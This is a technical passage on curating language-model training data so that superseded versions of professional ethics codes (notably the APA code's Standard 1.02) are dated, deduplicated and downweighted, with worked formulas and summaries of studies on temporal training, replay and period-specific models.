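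Another principle in de Martim's survey is that a rule's validity changes only through a recognised act, such as a vote or a binding court decision. A curator should therefore not let a program infer that a rule has lapsed because people have stopped mentioning it or because a similar, newer text exists. When an issuer appears to have replaced a rule without saying so, a person should decide whether the old rule still applies. The survey is theoretical and includes no test of whether such metadata improve any system's answers. It also concerns legislation, for which governments maintain official histories. Professional bodies seldom publish their codes in these formats, so a curator would mostly have to borrow the fields and fill them in by hand.

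### Finding a document's date

A curator can try five sources, starting with the most reliable.

The APA's 2017 pamphlet gives the adoption and effective dates of the 2002 code and its two later amendments, and lists twelve editions and amendments going back to 1953. For versions before 2002, the list mostly gives publication years, which can mislead. For example, the 1990 entry is for a code that the association had amended in June 1989.

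The record needs the crawl date as well as the address, because an issuer's website can change between visits. The American Counseling Association has taken its draft code offline and plans to publish the final version at the same address in fall 2026. A crawler that returned to this address over a year or two could save a draft, a notice and the final code.

**Page metadata.** Many web pages carry a publication date in hidden header fields or in the labels around their visible text. *htmldate* (Barbaresi, 2020) introduced a free program that looks for these dates. The project has since compared it with five similar programs on 1,000 pages, counting only the exact day as correct. The table converts the June 2026 rates in htmldate's *Evaluation* into approximate numbers of pages.

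| Program | Right date | Wrong date | No date |
|---|---|---|---|
| htmldate, extensive mode | 903 | 91 | 6 |
| htmldate, fast mode | 861 | 71 | 68 |
| newspaper4k | 680 | 66 | 254 |
| news-please | 680 | 125 | 195 |
| articleDateExtractor | 656 | 119 | 225 |
| goose3 | 545 | 41 | 414 |
| date_guesser | 544 | 110 | 346 |

Extensive mode finds 42 more correct dates than fast mode, but also 20 more wrong ones. For a curator who can leave a date blank, fast mode is better if a wrong date does more than about twice as much harm as a correct date does good.

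Performance on professional codes could be much worse. The test pages were mainly German news articles and blogs, and the project included only pages whose dates people could clearly determine. The target was also the date of the page, so returning the 2024 update date that the journal page shows above the APA code would count as a success, although it is useless for dating the code. There appear to be no published figures for PDFs of codes.

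If a page gives only a year and the user asks for a full date, htmldate fills in the middle of the year. An article dated only "2010" would then seem to come from after June 1, when the new wording of Standard 1.02 took effect, even if someone wrote it in January. The record should therefore state how precise each date is and leave "2010" as a year.

News sites often put the publication date in an article's web address, which helps to date commentary. For copies of codes, the date in the address is only sometimes right. The file name of University College Cork's copy of the American Psychological Association's code correctly includes 2002. The address of the Palo Alto copy includes 2013, probably the year someone uploaded the file, which would make the same code look three years newer than the amendment that replaced part of it. *Ethics Code Excerpts* (2020), from the Society for Industrial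 and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), has February 28, 2020 in its address but reproduces standards from the edition effective in 2017. According to the htmldate project, neither the address nor the server's response is a reliable guide to when someone wrote a page.

Codes often print their effective date in a footer, but scanning can corrupt it. In the District of Columbia's copy of the 2010 edition of the American Psychological Association's code, "June 1, 2003" has become "June 11 2003". A date parser would accept the wrong date, but checking it against the register would reveal the error, since no version took effect on June 11.

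Searching for phrases that only one version contains is more dependable. Choosing them takes some care, as the rules on conflicts in the APA's code show.

| Phrase | 2002 code | 2010 and 2017 editions, main text | Appendix with marked changes | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "may adhere to the requirements of the law" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "clarify the nature of the conflict" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
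| "Under no circumstances may this standard" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "consistent with the General Principles and Ethical Standards" | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The second phrase is a poor test. The APA added it to Standard 1.02 in 2010, but Standard 1.03, on conflicts with employers, had contained it since 2002. The third separates old from new but also matches the draft. Only the fourth identifies the wording in force. If the first and fourth both occur, the document probably contains the marked-up amendment or quotes both versions, and a person or a more careful program should split it before labelling it.

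Wording can also help identify the edition of an undated page. The University of Colorado's copy of the APA's *Ethics Code* commits members "to adhere to" the code, while the 2002 edition has "comply with". This wording and the copy's older numbering suggest the 1992 edition, but a curator should compare the full texts before recording this.

As a last resort, a curator can train a classifier to estimate when a document was written, using its vocabulary and the events it mentions. This might work for commentary, but it is poorly suited to professional codes because each edition repeats most of the previous one. The classifier would tend to date a 2017 edition to 2002 if almost all of its sentences came from the 2002 edition. No accuracy figures for classifiers on professional codes appear to exist, so a curator would have to measure their errors before relying on them.

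### What a crawl date can establish

A crawler cannot copy a page that does not exist yet. If it saved the same text on dates *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, then someone wrote that text no later than the earliest of them:

date of writing ≤ min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …)

The crawl date doesn't limit how old a text can be. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *DATEDGPT* but still divide their training data by crawl year, because they only want to keep later text out.

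A page's text can help establish the earliest date it could have been written. If an undated page describes the APA's vote of February 20, 2010, and a crawler first saved it on March 3, 2014, it must have been written between those dates. The writer could therefore have known about the amendment, but we can't tell whether the 2002 wording was still in effect then. A page that quotes the old wording without mentioning any dated event could come from any time between 2002 and its first crawl.

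In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) studied how much old material recent crawls contain, using Wikipedia because its full edit history is public. They collected monthly versions of the 5,000 most edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. On every version, they measured each model's perplexity, a score of how poorly a model predicts a text, so the lowest score marks the most familiar version. They called the month with the lowest average the model's effective cutoff. To check their results, they searched nearly four trillion tokens of public training data for copies of the articles and matched each copy to its closest version.

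RedPajama, an open training corpus, includes a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Yet more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents that Cheng and colleagues found in it were versions from before 2023, which came largely from web crawls. The model trained on RedPajama was most familiar with versions from around mid-2019. Adding the current text to a corpus does not remove or outnumber the old copies.

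Excluding a website does not remove old copies of its text on other sites either. Another corpus, RefinedWeb, excludes all pages from Wikipedia's own site. Models trained on it still learned Wikipedia text from copies elsewhere, and their effective cutoff was around January 2020, though the crawls ran to February 2023. Similarly, a curator who blocked the APA's website and added its current code by hand would still collect the 2002 code from university websites.

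Cheng and colleagues found that the effective cutoff for New York Times articles matched the end of the training data. Each article has one main version, so there were no older versions to make the effective cutoff earlier. Codes of ethics are revised repeatedly, as Wikipedia articles are, but every few years instead of every few days, and the share of old copies in a corpus could be quite different from 80%.

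Later work mostly assumes this problem exists. Yan and colleagues used the same perplexity test on financial headlines and found that their 2020 model's scores rose steadily for news after its cutoff. This supports using crawl dates to exclude later text, but it doesn't show how much older text each yearly slice contains. Vladika and colleagues found that older medical reviews are more common in OLMo 2's training data, which is consistent with *Dated Data* but for a different kind of document. Nobody seems to have counted the versions of professional codes in a training corpus.

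### Grouping versions and removing copies

A version family contains all versions of a code, their copies, and the commentary on each. The search method in *Dated Data* is a starting point for building one. For each Wikipedia article, Cheng and colleagues retrieved the ten documents with the most similar keywords. They kept a document if changing at most 20% of its characters would turn it into some version of the article, and assigned it to the version that required the fewest changes.

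A curator can apply the same idea to a code. Suppose it has 80,000 characters, its old and new versions differ by 800, and a poor scan of the new one contains 2,000 character errors. The scan is about 2,000 changes from the new version and about 2,800 from the old. Both distances are well within the 20% limit of 16,000, so the scan belongs to the family. Most of the errors add equally to both distances, so the smaller one still points to the new version. The method breaks down for partial copies. An extract that leaves out every amended provision is equally close to both versions, so the curator should record the family and leave the version blank.

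Removing duplicates before this step can destroy the version a curator wants. Many programs break each document into short runs of words and divide the number of runs that two documents share by the number of different runs in the pair. If two editions of a code each have 12,000 five-word runs and share 11,900 of them, their similarity is

11,900 / (12,000 + 12,000 − 11,900) ≈ 98%

A program that deletes one of any two documents that are more than 80% similar would therefore keep only one edition. If it compared single provisions instead, it would keep both wordings of Standard 1.02, which share 17 of their 87 distinct five-word runs, or about 20%.

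Duplicate removal also misses many real copies. Cheng and colleagues found two documents in C4, a widely used corpus, that differed only in spacing and had both survived deduplication. They found exact duplicates in RedPajama after its developers had removed repeated paragraphs. Other surviving copies differed only in citation numbers.

These two failures can combine to move a model's effective cutoff earlier. The Pile, another open corpus, contained three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, which its developers had included on purpose. Models trained on the Pile were most familiar with text from that month. When Pythia's developers retrained it on a deduplicated version of the Pile, its effective cutoff moved earlier. Deduplication had removed the deliberate copies of the newest text but left older variants from web crawls.

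A safer order for a curator is:

1. Find every document that shares substantial text with a known version of the code.
2. Separate main text, appendices and quotations, and match each provision to the closest known wording.
3. Remove duplicates only among copies with the same wordings.
4. Record how many copies of each wording there were, since these numbers are the starting point for setting sampling weights.

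Matching provisions takes more computation than comparing whole documents. But the curator needs to do it only for documents that resemble a known code, which will be a very small part of a web corpus.

### Which errors do most harm

Whether a dating error crosses an effective date matters more than its size. If a program dates a copy of the 2002 code to 2009 instead of 2004, the label is off by five years, but the 2002 wording of Standard 1.02 applied in both years. At the end of May 2010, an error of one day could point to the wrong version. A curator should therefore count how often records point to the wrong version, as well as how often their dates are wrong.

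Labelling a withdrawn rule as current is probably the most harmful mistake. An undated copy of the 2002 wording adds to averaging, but the same copy with a "2013" label trains the model to associate the old permission with a year in which it no longer applied. The opposite mistake, marking a current provision as superseded, deprives the model of correct text. Treating a draft as adopted makes a rule that nobody has to follow look binding. Two issuers that share the initials APA are easy to confuse, and confusing them can merge their version families into one. This ranking rests on reasoning about how models learn, since no published experiment compares the effects of these errors.

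The central register needs the most checking, because each mistake in it spreads to every copy. Two people can verify every entry against the issuer's own publications. Simple rules will catch many other errors without sampling. For example, two versions of a provision from one issuer should not be in force on the same day unless the issuer has allowed for it, and a document labelled with the 2010 wording cannot have a crawl date in 2009.

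For the rest, a curator can check a random sample of each status, with extra documents from the months around an effective date. A single sample from the whole collection would contain too few documents with rarer statuses. If a collection has 100,000 normative documents and 500 are drafts, a random sample of 400 would include about two drafts. Reviewers should identify the version from the text before they see the record, so that the existing label does not influence them.

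If reviewers check 300 documents marked "in force" and find withdrawn wording in 12, the estimated error rate is 4%, and the true rate is probably between 2% and 7%. If they find none, the true rate is probably below 1%. The reviewers should also note where each wrong date came from. If most came from web addresses, the curator can discard every date taken from web addresses and recheck the affected documents.

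## Setting sampling weights for superseded versions

Once the register shows which copies of a code contain superseded text, the curator decides how often the model should train on them. A sampling weight of 1 leaves a document's frequency unchanged. With a weight of 0.1, the training program uses about one copy in ten, and with a weight of 3, it uses each copy three times. A version's effective count is the sum of the weights of all its copies, or the number of copies at weight 1 that would have the same influence.

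A curator can set weights by age or by status. The age rule halves a document's weight every *h* years, so a document that is *a* years old gets

weight = 2^(−*a*/*h*)

The status rule gives a version in force a weight of 1 and every superseded version the same factor *w*, however old it is. The age rule is easy to apply to a whole corpus because it needs only a date, while the status rule needs the register.

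### A worked comparison

In this invented example, an issuer published versions of its code in 2002, 2010 and 2016, and the 2016 version is still in force in 2026. A corpus contains 600 copies of the 2002 version, 300 of the 2010 version and 100 of the 2016 version, and the curator has dated each copy by its version. The table gives the effective counts.

| Rule | 2002 version | 2010 version | 2016 version (current) | Current version's share |
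|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 600 | 300 | 100 | 10% |
| Age, *h* = 5 years | 22 | 33 | 25 | 32% |
| Status, *w* = 0.1 | 60 | 30 | 100 | 53% |
| Status, *w* = 0.028 | 17 | 8 | 100 | 80% |
| Deletion, *w* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The age rule triples the current version's share, but it also cuts that version's effective count from 100 to 25 because the version is ten years old. The 2010 version, which is no longer binding, becomes the most common of the three.

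Waiting doesn't raise the current version's share, because all three counts halve every five years. The share stays at 32% while the version's effective count drops to 12.5 by 2031. A half-life of about 1.6 years would raise the share to 80% but cut the effective count to only 1.4. A training run has a fixed token budget, so the curator would scale up every weight in the corpus to fill it, but the code would still lose weight relative to newer pages on any subject.

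A text's age does not show whether it has been superseded. A code adopted in 1985 and never amended is fully in force, yet a five-year half-life would reduce 100 copies of it to about a third of one copy. The same rule would give the APA's unadopted draft of December 2024 a weight of nearly 0.8, while the 2010 wording of Standard 1.02, which psychologists have to follow, would get about 0.1.

The result also depends on which date the curator uses. If all the copies came from one 2026 crawl, weighting by crawl date would leave the current version at 10%. If the curator dated the Palo Alto reprint of the APA's 2002 code by the year in its web address, the reprint's weight would rise from 0.036 to 0.165.

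One compromise is to start reducing a version's weight when its issuer replaces it. In the example, the current version would keep its 100 copies and have a share of 42%. A version replaced last year would keep most of its weight, which is useful while disciplinary bodies are still hearing complaints under it.

### Calculating the factor for a target share

Instead of guessing *w*, a curator can choose the share *s* that the current version should have. If *n*_current and *n*_old are the numbers of current and superseded copies, then

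*s* = *n*_current / (*n*_current + *w* × *n*_old)

and solving for *w* gives

*w* = *n*_current(1 − *s*) / (*s* × *n*_old)

For a target share of 80% in the example, *w* = 100 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 900) ≈ 0.028. Raising the target sharply reduces the effective counts of superseded versions. The 2010 version has an effective count of 33 at a target of 50%, 8 at 80%, and fewer than 2 at 95%.

The formula assumes that the curator has found every old copy. A target of 80% allows 25 effective copies of superseded text. If the matching program misses 5% of the 900 old copies, 45 remain at full weight, and even deleting all the others would raise the current version's share to only 69%.

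Raising the weight of the current version solves this problem. The current version's share depends only on the ratio between the two weights, and a share of 80% requires a ratio of 36 to 1. Weights of 6 and 1/6 therefore give the same share as 1 and 1/36, but leave six times as much of both kinds of text. With the 45 missed copies included, a weight of 6 for the current version and 0.1 for the old copies found would give a share of 82%. Repeating a document encourages a model to memorise it word for word, which may be what a curator wants for a code in force. The repetition adds little training time, since 600 copies of a 20,000-token code come to 12 million tokens, about 0.001% of a trillion-token corpus.

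The curator also has to decide what counts as a copy. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) explains that FineWeb-Edu, an educational web corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, deliberately keeps duplicates from different crawl snapshots. Such a corpus could therefore contain many copies of a university page that has displayed an old code for ten years, but only one or two copies of a page posted last spring. A curator who counted web addresses instead of stored copies would set *w* too high.

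Two cases need separate treatment. A newly released version may have only five copies against 1,000 of the old one. Reaching 80% by downweighting alone would then leave little more than one effective copy of the old text, so it is better to raise the new version's weight. When an issuer withdraws a rule without replacing it, as the American Bar Association's council did with Standard 206, *n*_current is zero and the formula gives *w* = 0 for every target. The curator must then choose the old text's effective count directly and give full weight to text that reports the withdrawal.

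Each provision has its own status in the register, so *w* should apply to individual provisions where possible. A curator can keep an old edition whole and multiply the training loss by *w* only on the superseded passages. Over many copies, this has much the same effect on what the model learns from those passages as sampling them less often.

### How the share affects a model's answers

If nothing in the context indicates a date, the averaging calculation predicts that the model will give the current wording a probability equal to its share of the sampled versions. In practice, training might also favour one version for reasons other than frequency.

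Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a related case by training small models on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions. When the two were equally common and the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the right solution. This slight preference disappeared in nearly all the tests where the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, and the outcome then depended mostly on frequency. When 60% of the solutions were false, the model preferred the false one in 72% of pairs, and when 80% were false, it did so in 90%.

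A superseded code resembles the consistent false rule, since each copy contains the same text. If the result carries over, a model would favor the current version only slightly more than half the time at a 53% share, and about nine times in ten at 80%, which is a reason to aim for a share well above half. But the result comes from small models trained on mathematics, and a code's old and new wordings don't differ in the way that right and wrong answers to a math problem do.

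The effect of a given change in frequency also varies between models. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment that continued training existing models on 4,000 sentences, varying only how often competing candidates appeared with certain keywords. In all nine runs, greater exposure to a candidate made the model more likely to choose it. The average effect was about ten times as large for a Ministral model as for a Llama model (0.531 against 0.054). A curator should therefore test *s* on the model in question and not treat it as a forecast of how often the model will answer correctly.

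### Downweighting compared with deletion

Deletion has some advantages. A model cannot recite a rule that never appeared in its training data, and the curator does not have to choose a weighting factor. Deletion is the right choice for text that was never in force as a rule, such as the garbled extract of the APA's amendment notice.

A model trained without an old version of a standard, such as the 2002 wording of Standard 1.02, could not answer questions about what it used to say. The model might also fail to recognise the old permission when a user pasted it from an out-of-date website and asked whether it still applied.

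Research on toxicity filtering provides some evidence for this second worry. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models on data from which they had removed documents that a classifier scored as toxic. The models produced less toxic text but were worse at identifying it. Removing the least toxic documents instead gave the best identification results. Toxic language is a much broader category than one repealed rule, so the comparison only suggests that a model needs examples of what it should recognise.

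A very low *w* can have nearly the same effect as deletion. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency in the training data strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. Random sampling can also remove every copy of a version, and this is more likely for rare versions. If a corpus has ten copies of an old edition and the program keeps each with a probability of 0.028, there is about a 75% chance that it keeps none.

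A minimum effective count for each version prevents this. With a minimum of 20 in the example, the two old versions would together have 40 effective copies, and the current version's share would be 71% instead of 80%. No study gives the right minimum for a code of ethics. A curator could train small models with several values and see which ones stop answering questions about the old version correctly. Date labels may also allow a higher *w*, because the model can use them to tell the versions apart.

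Downweighting is also easier to reverse. *MEMOIR* (2026), a design for the stored memory of AI agents, marks a replaced item as retired but keeps it, so the system can restore it if it turns out to be compatible with its replacement. A curator can do the same by storing weights in a separate table and leaving the corpus unchanged. If a version's status proves wrong, the curator can correct its weight for the next training run, but this won't fix models already trained with the wrong weight.

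### Commentary on old versions

An article about a superseded rule may apply it, criticise it or explain how it changed. A single weighting factor for everything linked to the old version would treat these articles alike. The starting weights below are based on judgement, since nobody appears to have tested weights for commentary.

| Type of commentary | Starting weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that applies the old rule as current | *w* | It teaches the same outdated answer as the rule |
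| Criticism of the old rule | 1 | Its arguments do not lapse with the rule |
| An account of the amendment | 1 or more | It connects both versions and may give the date |
| Discussion of an unchanged provision | 1 | The provision is still in force |

An age rule works badly for Standard 1.02. With a five-year half-life, a 2009 article attacking the permission to follow the law would have a weight of about 0.09 in 2026, while the Palo Alto reprint of the permission, dated by its web address, would have almost twice that.

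Keeping criticism at full weight preserves superseded wording in the training data, because critics quote the rules they criticise. Suppose the invented corpus also contains 200 articles on the 2016 revision. All of them quote the old wording, and 120 also quote the new one. With *w* = 0.028 for old copies of the code and a weight of 1 for the articles, the old wording has 225 effective occurrences and the new wording has 220. The new wording's share is then 49%, far below the 80% the curator planned for.

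Those quotations appear in a different context from the bare rule. A phrase such as "the former standard allowed" could teach the model to associate the old wording with the past. However, research on finetuning suggests that such phrases may not be enough. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that models finetuned on documents that flagged a claim as false came to treat the claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a similar result for documents that began with a warning that they were synthetic and meant to make the model believe something false. The warnings weakened the effect but did not remove it, although the models could easily identify the documents as false when asked directly.

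These experiments concerned invented facts in finetuning, whereas a withdrawn rule is a true fact about the past. They still suggest that a curator cannot rely on an article's disapproval to cancel out the rule it quotes. The best compromise is probably to lower the loss weight on the quoted rule and keep the surrounding criticism at full weight, so that the model can learn the argument with less practice at reciting the rule. An article that compares two wordings line by line consists mostly of quotations, so the curator should leave it intact.

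### Studies of data age and sampling by date

Research on data age mostly uses general text and dates each page by when a crawler copied it. Longpre and colleagues trained four 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They finetuned each model on news, Twitter and science tasks, then tested it on data from different years. Performance fell by about 0.4 points for each year between the end of the pretraining data and the test, even when the finetuning data came from the same year as the test. The loss was steeper when the test was newer than the pretraining data, but newer models also did worse on older tests, such as those from the Obama years. The 2022 version could include everything that crawlers had saved earlier, so adding recent text hurt performance on questions about the past even without deleting older text.

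Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, varied the sampling rates directly. They trained models on 114 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl from 2013 to 2024, adding one month at a time. In most variants, each month's training took a fixed percentage of its data from the newest month and split the rest equally among the older months. One variant, which resembles the age rule, took 50% from the newest month, 25% from the previous ten months together, 12.5% from the ten before those, and so on.

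The table shows how well models with 3 billion parameters predicted text from about the same date as their latest training data. The scores are log-perplexity relative to that of a model trained on all months at once, so lower is better.

| Share from the newest month | PyTorch documentation | NumPy documentation | Stack Overflow | Mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.171 | 0.045 | 0.104 | −0.008 |
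| 50%, rest equal | 0.110 | 0.062 | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| 70%, rest equal | 0.101 | 0.073 | 0.086 | 0.009 |
| 90%, rest equal | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.076 | 0.016 |
| 50%, rest halving with age | 0.087 | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.013 |

More old data helped with mathematics and NumPy, a programming library dating from 1995, but hurt with Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, and PyTorch, a library first released in 2016. Li and colleagues concluded that a flat 70% for the newest month usually beat the halving scheme, and they recommended about 50% or slightly more as a practical compromise. In this table, however, the halving scheme beat the flat 70% on both sets of software documentation. Software documentation comes in numbered releases, so it is the closest material in the study to versioned normative text.

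Still, that result only weakly supports an age rule. The test measured how well a model predicted each release's documentation, not whether it could tell which release was current. Old data hurt performance on PyTorch partly because many of the older snapshots predate the library.

In the same study, Li and colleagues tried removing text from newer months if it had appeared in older ones, within windows of about ten months. This slightly improved predictions of Wikipedia text, but the NumPy score worsened from 0.038 to 0.088 in one comparison. They didn't use this deduplication in their main experiments because it can delete lightly edited updates, which can include new editions of a code of rules.

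Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, compared training on all of FineWeb up to a given year with training on only the last five years, and measured how well the models predicted text from the following year. The five-year window usually did better on general web text and PubMed, but had no clear advantage on arXiv. They therefore advise against discarding old data and propose sampling rates that fall with age, though they did not test those rates.

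*Dated Data* showed that recent crawls contain many old versions, so a five-year window would not exclude a university's copy of a 2002 code. Predicting next year's web text is also a different goal from stating a rule correctly, because a model that predicts the old code will score well on the first if people keep posting it.

Thomas and colleagues give more direct guidance on choosing between weighting schemes. When they tested the two data mixtures on text from the most recent year, the mixture that did better also did better the next year in 97% of cases. On general web text, five-year-old tests picked the better mixture only 51% of the time, which is about chance. For a code, the equivalent is to compare candidate values of *w* on questions about the version now in force. The comparison should also include questions about earlier versions, so that it does not simply favor deleting them.

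Weighting a whole corpus by age may also change which year a language model treats as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that this depends on how often the training data pair each year with past, present and future tenses. Giving newer pages more weight could therefore make the model treat a later year as the present, which might help with questions that give no date. Changing the weights of a few hundred codes would hardly affect this.

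### Weighting by supersession status

No published study appears to have weighted pretraining text by whether its issuer had superseded it, though researchers may have done something similar under another name.

The closest work on training data is *When to Review* (2026), which studies how to schedule repeated material when a model continues training. It built its new training data by comparing two dated snapshots of Wikipedia and taking the inserted sentences and the updated version of each changed passage. The old versions therefore had a weight of zero in that new data. However, the model had already learned from older text in its original training, so this method updates an existing model and does not show what *w* should be from the start.

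Researchers have tested supersession more directly in the memories of AI agents, where a program stores statements and gives the model the relevant ones for each question. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found that an obsolete statement did more harm than an unrelated one of the same kind, even when the model also had the correction. It recommends retiring, downweighting or marking obsolete statements.

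*TASK Memory* (2026) measured the effect of linking old entries to new ones, using 100 stored memories, 50 of which were later revised. In one set-up with Qwen3-8B, automatic links cut answers with the old value from 53.3% to 8.7% and raised answers with the current value from 33.3% to 79.3%. In a similar set-up with Llama-3.1-8B, the links eliminated outdated answers, but correct answers also fell, from 70.0% to 59.3%. A curator who measured only how often the model repeated the old rule would have missed that loss.

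## Training in date order or by separate periods

Besides reweighting the versions of a code, a curator can use their recorded dates to decide when each one appears in training, or to divide them among several models. Neither method adds the dates to the text.

Most developers shuffle their corpus, so pages from 2013 and 2024 are mixed throughout training. In date-ordered training, the model trains on the oldest text first and the newest last. This exploits a weakness of neural networks called forgetting, in which each update fits the latest batch of text and can weaken what the model learned from earlier batches. Where old and new text conflict, the model ends up closer to the new.

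A simple calculation shows what this could do to Standard 1.02 of the American Psychological Association's code. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the 2002 wording, and suppose that each copy moves *p* a fraction *r* of the way towards the wording it contains. With 300 old and 100 new copies in shuffled order, *p* hovers around 0.75. If all the old copies come first, *p* is close to 1 when the new ones begin, and each new copy multiplies it by 1 − *r*. After 100 new copies,

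*p* ≈ (1 − *r*)^100

which is about 0.37 for *r* = 0.01 and 0.05 for *r* = 0.03. Real training is messier, because the model also updates on everything that comes between the copies. But the calculation shows that order doesn't remove the need for enough copies. After only five new ones, *p* would still be 0.95 or 0.86.

### Ordered against shuffled data

Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, compared training on shuffled data with training in date order. They trained models with 6 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens of Common Crawl pages in 24 European languages. They trained one model on shuffled pages and the other on yearly snapshots in order from 2018 to 2025, with about 315 billion tokens per year. After each year's data, they branched off a copy of the second model and trained it for a further 30,000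 steps while lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak (a cooldown), which produced eight finished models, one for each cutoff year.

To test them, Fabre and colleagues built KairosQA from Wikidata, an open database that attaches dates to many of its facts. Its 7,167 questions, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets in a given year, have answers that changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. The researchers kept only popular subjects, so that a wrong answer would more likely come from confusing the dates than from not knowing the subject. Every question states the year. In one version of the test, the model ranks up to four candidate answers, most of them correct for neighbouring years, and in the other it writes its own answer. About three-quarters of the questions for 2024 concern athletes' teams, coaches and awards.

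The ordered model trailed the shuffled one on general language tests for much of training but caught up in the final third. On KairosQA, the shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 and dropped close to chance for 2024, even though its data ran through 2024. Each ordered model did best on questions about the year just before its cutoff. The open models that Fabre and colleagues tested, from the Llama, Gemma, Olmo and Qwen families, also did worse on questions about more recent years. For Llama 3.1 this is partly unavoidable, since its data end in December 2023.

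The ordered model gained recent knowledge but did worse on older years. Fabre and colleagues tried to recover the old knowledge by merging the yearly models, that is, averaging their parameters. The table shows accuracy on the ranking test, where guessing scores about 25%. In the weighted merge, each yearly model counted twice as much as the one before it.

| Question year | Ordered model, 2025 cutoff (%) | Weighted merge (%) | Equal merge (%) |
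|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34.1 | 32.3 | 29.7 |
| 2019 | 33.2 | 32.3 | 29.0 |
| 2020 | 32.4 | 31.7 | 26.9 |
| 2021 | 33.8 | 32.2 | 25.3 |
| 2022 | 35.2 | 33.8 | 25.2 |
| 2023 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 24.4 |
| 2024 | 38.6 | 33.5 | 24.6 |
| 2025 | 38.3 | 29.6 | 23.7 |

Merging lowered scores for every year, including the older years it was meant to improve. The researchers also tried replay, which mixes older data back in. They repeated the last 30,000 steps with half new pages from 2025 and half educational pages from 2020. Scores for older years rose slightly on the ranking test but not on free answers, and scores for 2021 to 2025 fell. Changing the proportions only shifted the drop in scores from one period to the other.

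The 30,000 steps in the replay result contain about 126 billion tokens, or 5% of the training run, so a curator can shift which period a model knows best with a fairly small amount of text at the end.

The main comparison is confounded because the two models' training data covered different years. Fabre and colleagues had trained the shuffled model before the project began, on snapshots from 2020 to 2024, while the ordered model's data covered 2018 to 2025. The final ordered model therefore had an extra year of pages that could mention the coaches and prizewinners of 2024. The researchers argue that the additional early years gave it no advantage because those pages are of lower quality. To show that quality varies, they finished training the 2021 model on pages from 2024 instead of 2021, and its general language score rose from 71.7% to 73.2%. Their argument doesn't account for the extra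 pages from 2025.

The yearly models are better evidence that order matters. Their best year became later with each cutoff, whereas shuffled models had nearly the same profile regardless of training length. A cleaner experiment would shuffle exactly the pages that the ordered model used.

Even the ordered model scores low in absolute terms. When Fabre and colleagues cut the candidates for 2024 to two, the closest match to choosing between two wordings of a rule, it picked the right one about 58% of the time. On free answers, it scored about 0.4 out of 1 for the most popular tenth of subjects, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for the least popular half. Few professional codes are as widely discussed as a basketball team, though copies of a code have the advantage of repeating the same words.

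### Replay when updating an existing model

Developers can keep a model current by continuing its pretraining on each new batch of data instead of starting again. This is also training in date order, so forgetting is a concern here too. Li and colleagues compared several remedies using monthly web snapshots. The table gives results for models with 3 billion parameters. Scores are relative log-perplexity, as in the earlier comparison of sampling rates, so lower is better. "Older" means months or software releases from before the model's latest data.

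| Training data at each update | Web text, older | Web text, current | NumPy documentation, older | PyTorch documentation, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New month only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.054 | −0.020 |
| Half new, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| Full retraining about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.035 |

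Half replay removed most of the forgetting on general web text but slightly worsened results on the current month. When Li and colleagues also lowered the peak learning rate with each update, the updated model came close to or beat the retrained series on nearly all measures of general web text, with 2.6 times less computation. Techniques that changed only the optimizer or penalised large changes to the model reduced forgetting much less.

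Replay helped with NumPy and hurt with PyTorch on both older and current software releases. Of the four models, the one updated only on new months best predicted old PyTorch documentation, so training on new pages does not necessarily erase knowledge of old versions.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with facts. When they scored only the proper nouns in Wikipedia passages, models without replay remained competitive on older versions, even for passages that had not changed. The score for a given month's Wikipedia often peaked years after the model had trained on that month's crawl. One explanation is that later crawls repeat the same knowledge.

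These results seem to conflict with those of Fabre and colleagues, who found that replay could not avoid the trade-off. But they replayed data from a single year, and only at the end of training. The tests also differ. Predicting an old web page mostly requires knowledge that doesn't contradict anything newer, whereas the correct name in KairosQA changes each year, so raising the probability of the 2020 name can lower that of the 2025 name. KairosQA is the closer comparison for rules, because two wordings of one rule also compete for the same place in a sentence.

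### A separate model for each period

Training separate models avoids this competition because a question about 2008 goes only to models trained on no later text. Dhingra and colleagues had already tried this in 2021 with an ensemble of yearly models.

Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, divided a sample of 100 billion tokens of educational web text into six two-year slices from 2013 to 2024. They trained one small model, called an expert, on each slice. Every expert has 480 million parameters. When a question arrives with a date, the system masks the experts from later periods, which means that it ignores their predictions. It then combines the others:

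*P*(next word) = Σ *w*ₖ *P*ₖ(next word)

Here *P*ₖ is the probability from expert *k*, and the weights *w*ₖ add up to 1. The researchers tried equal weights and weights that a small network called a router chooses from the text. In a third version, they trained the router and then also adjusted the expert for each document's period. The baseline used only the expert whose slice contained the query date.

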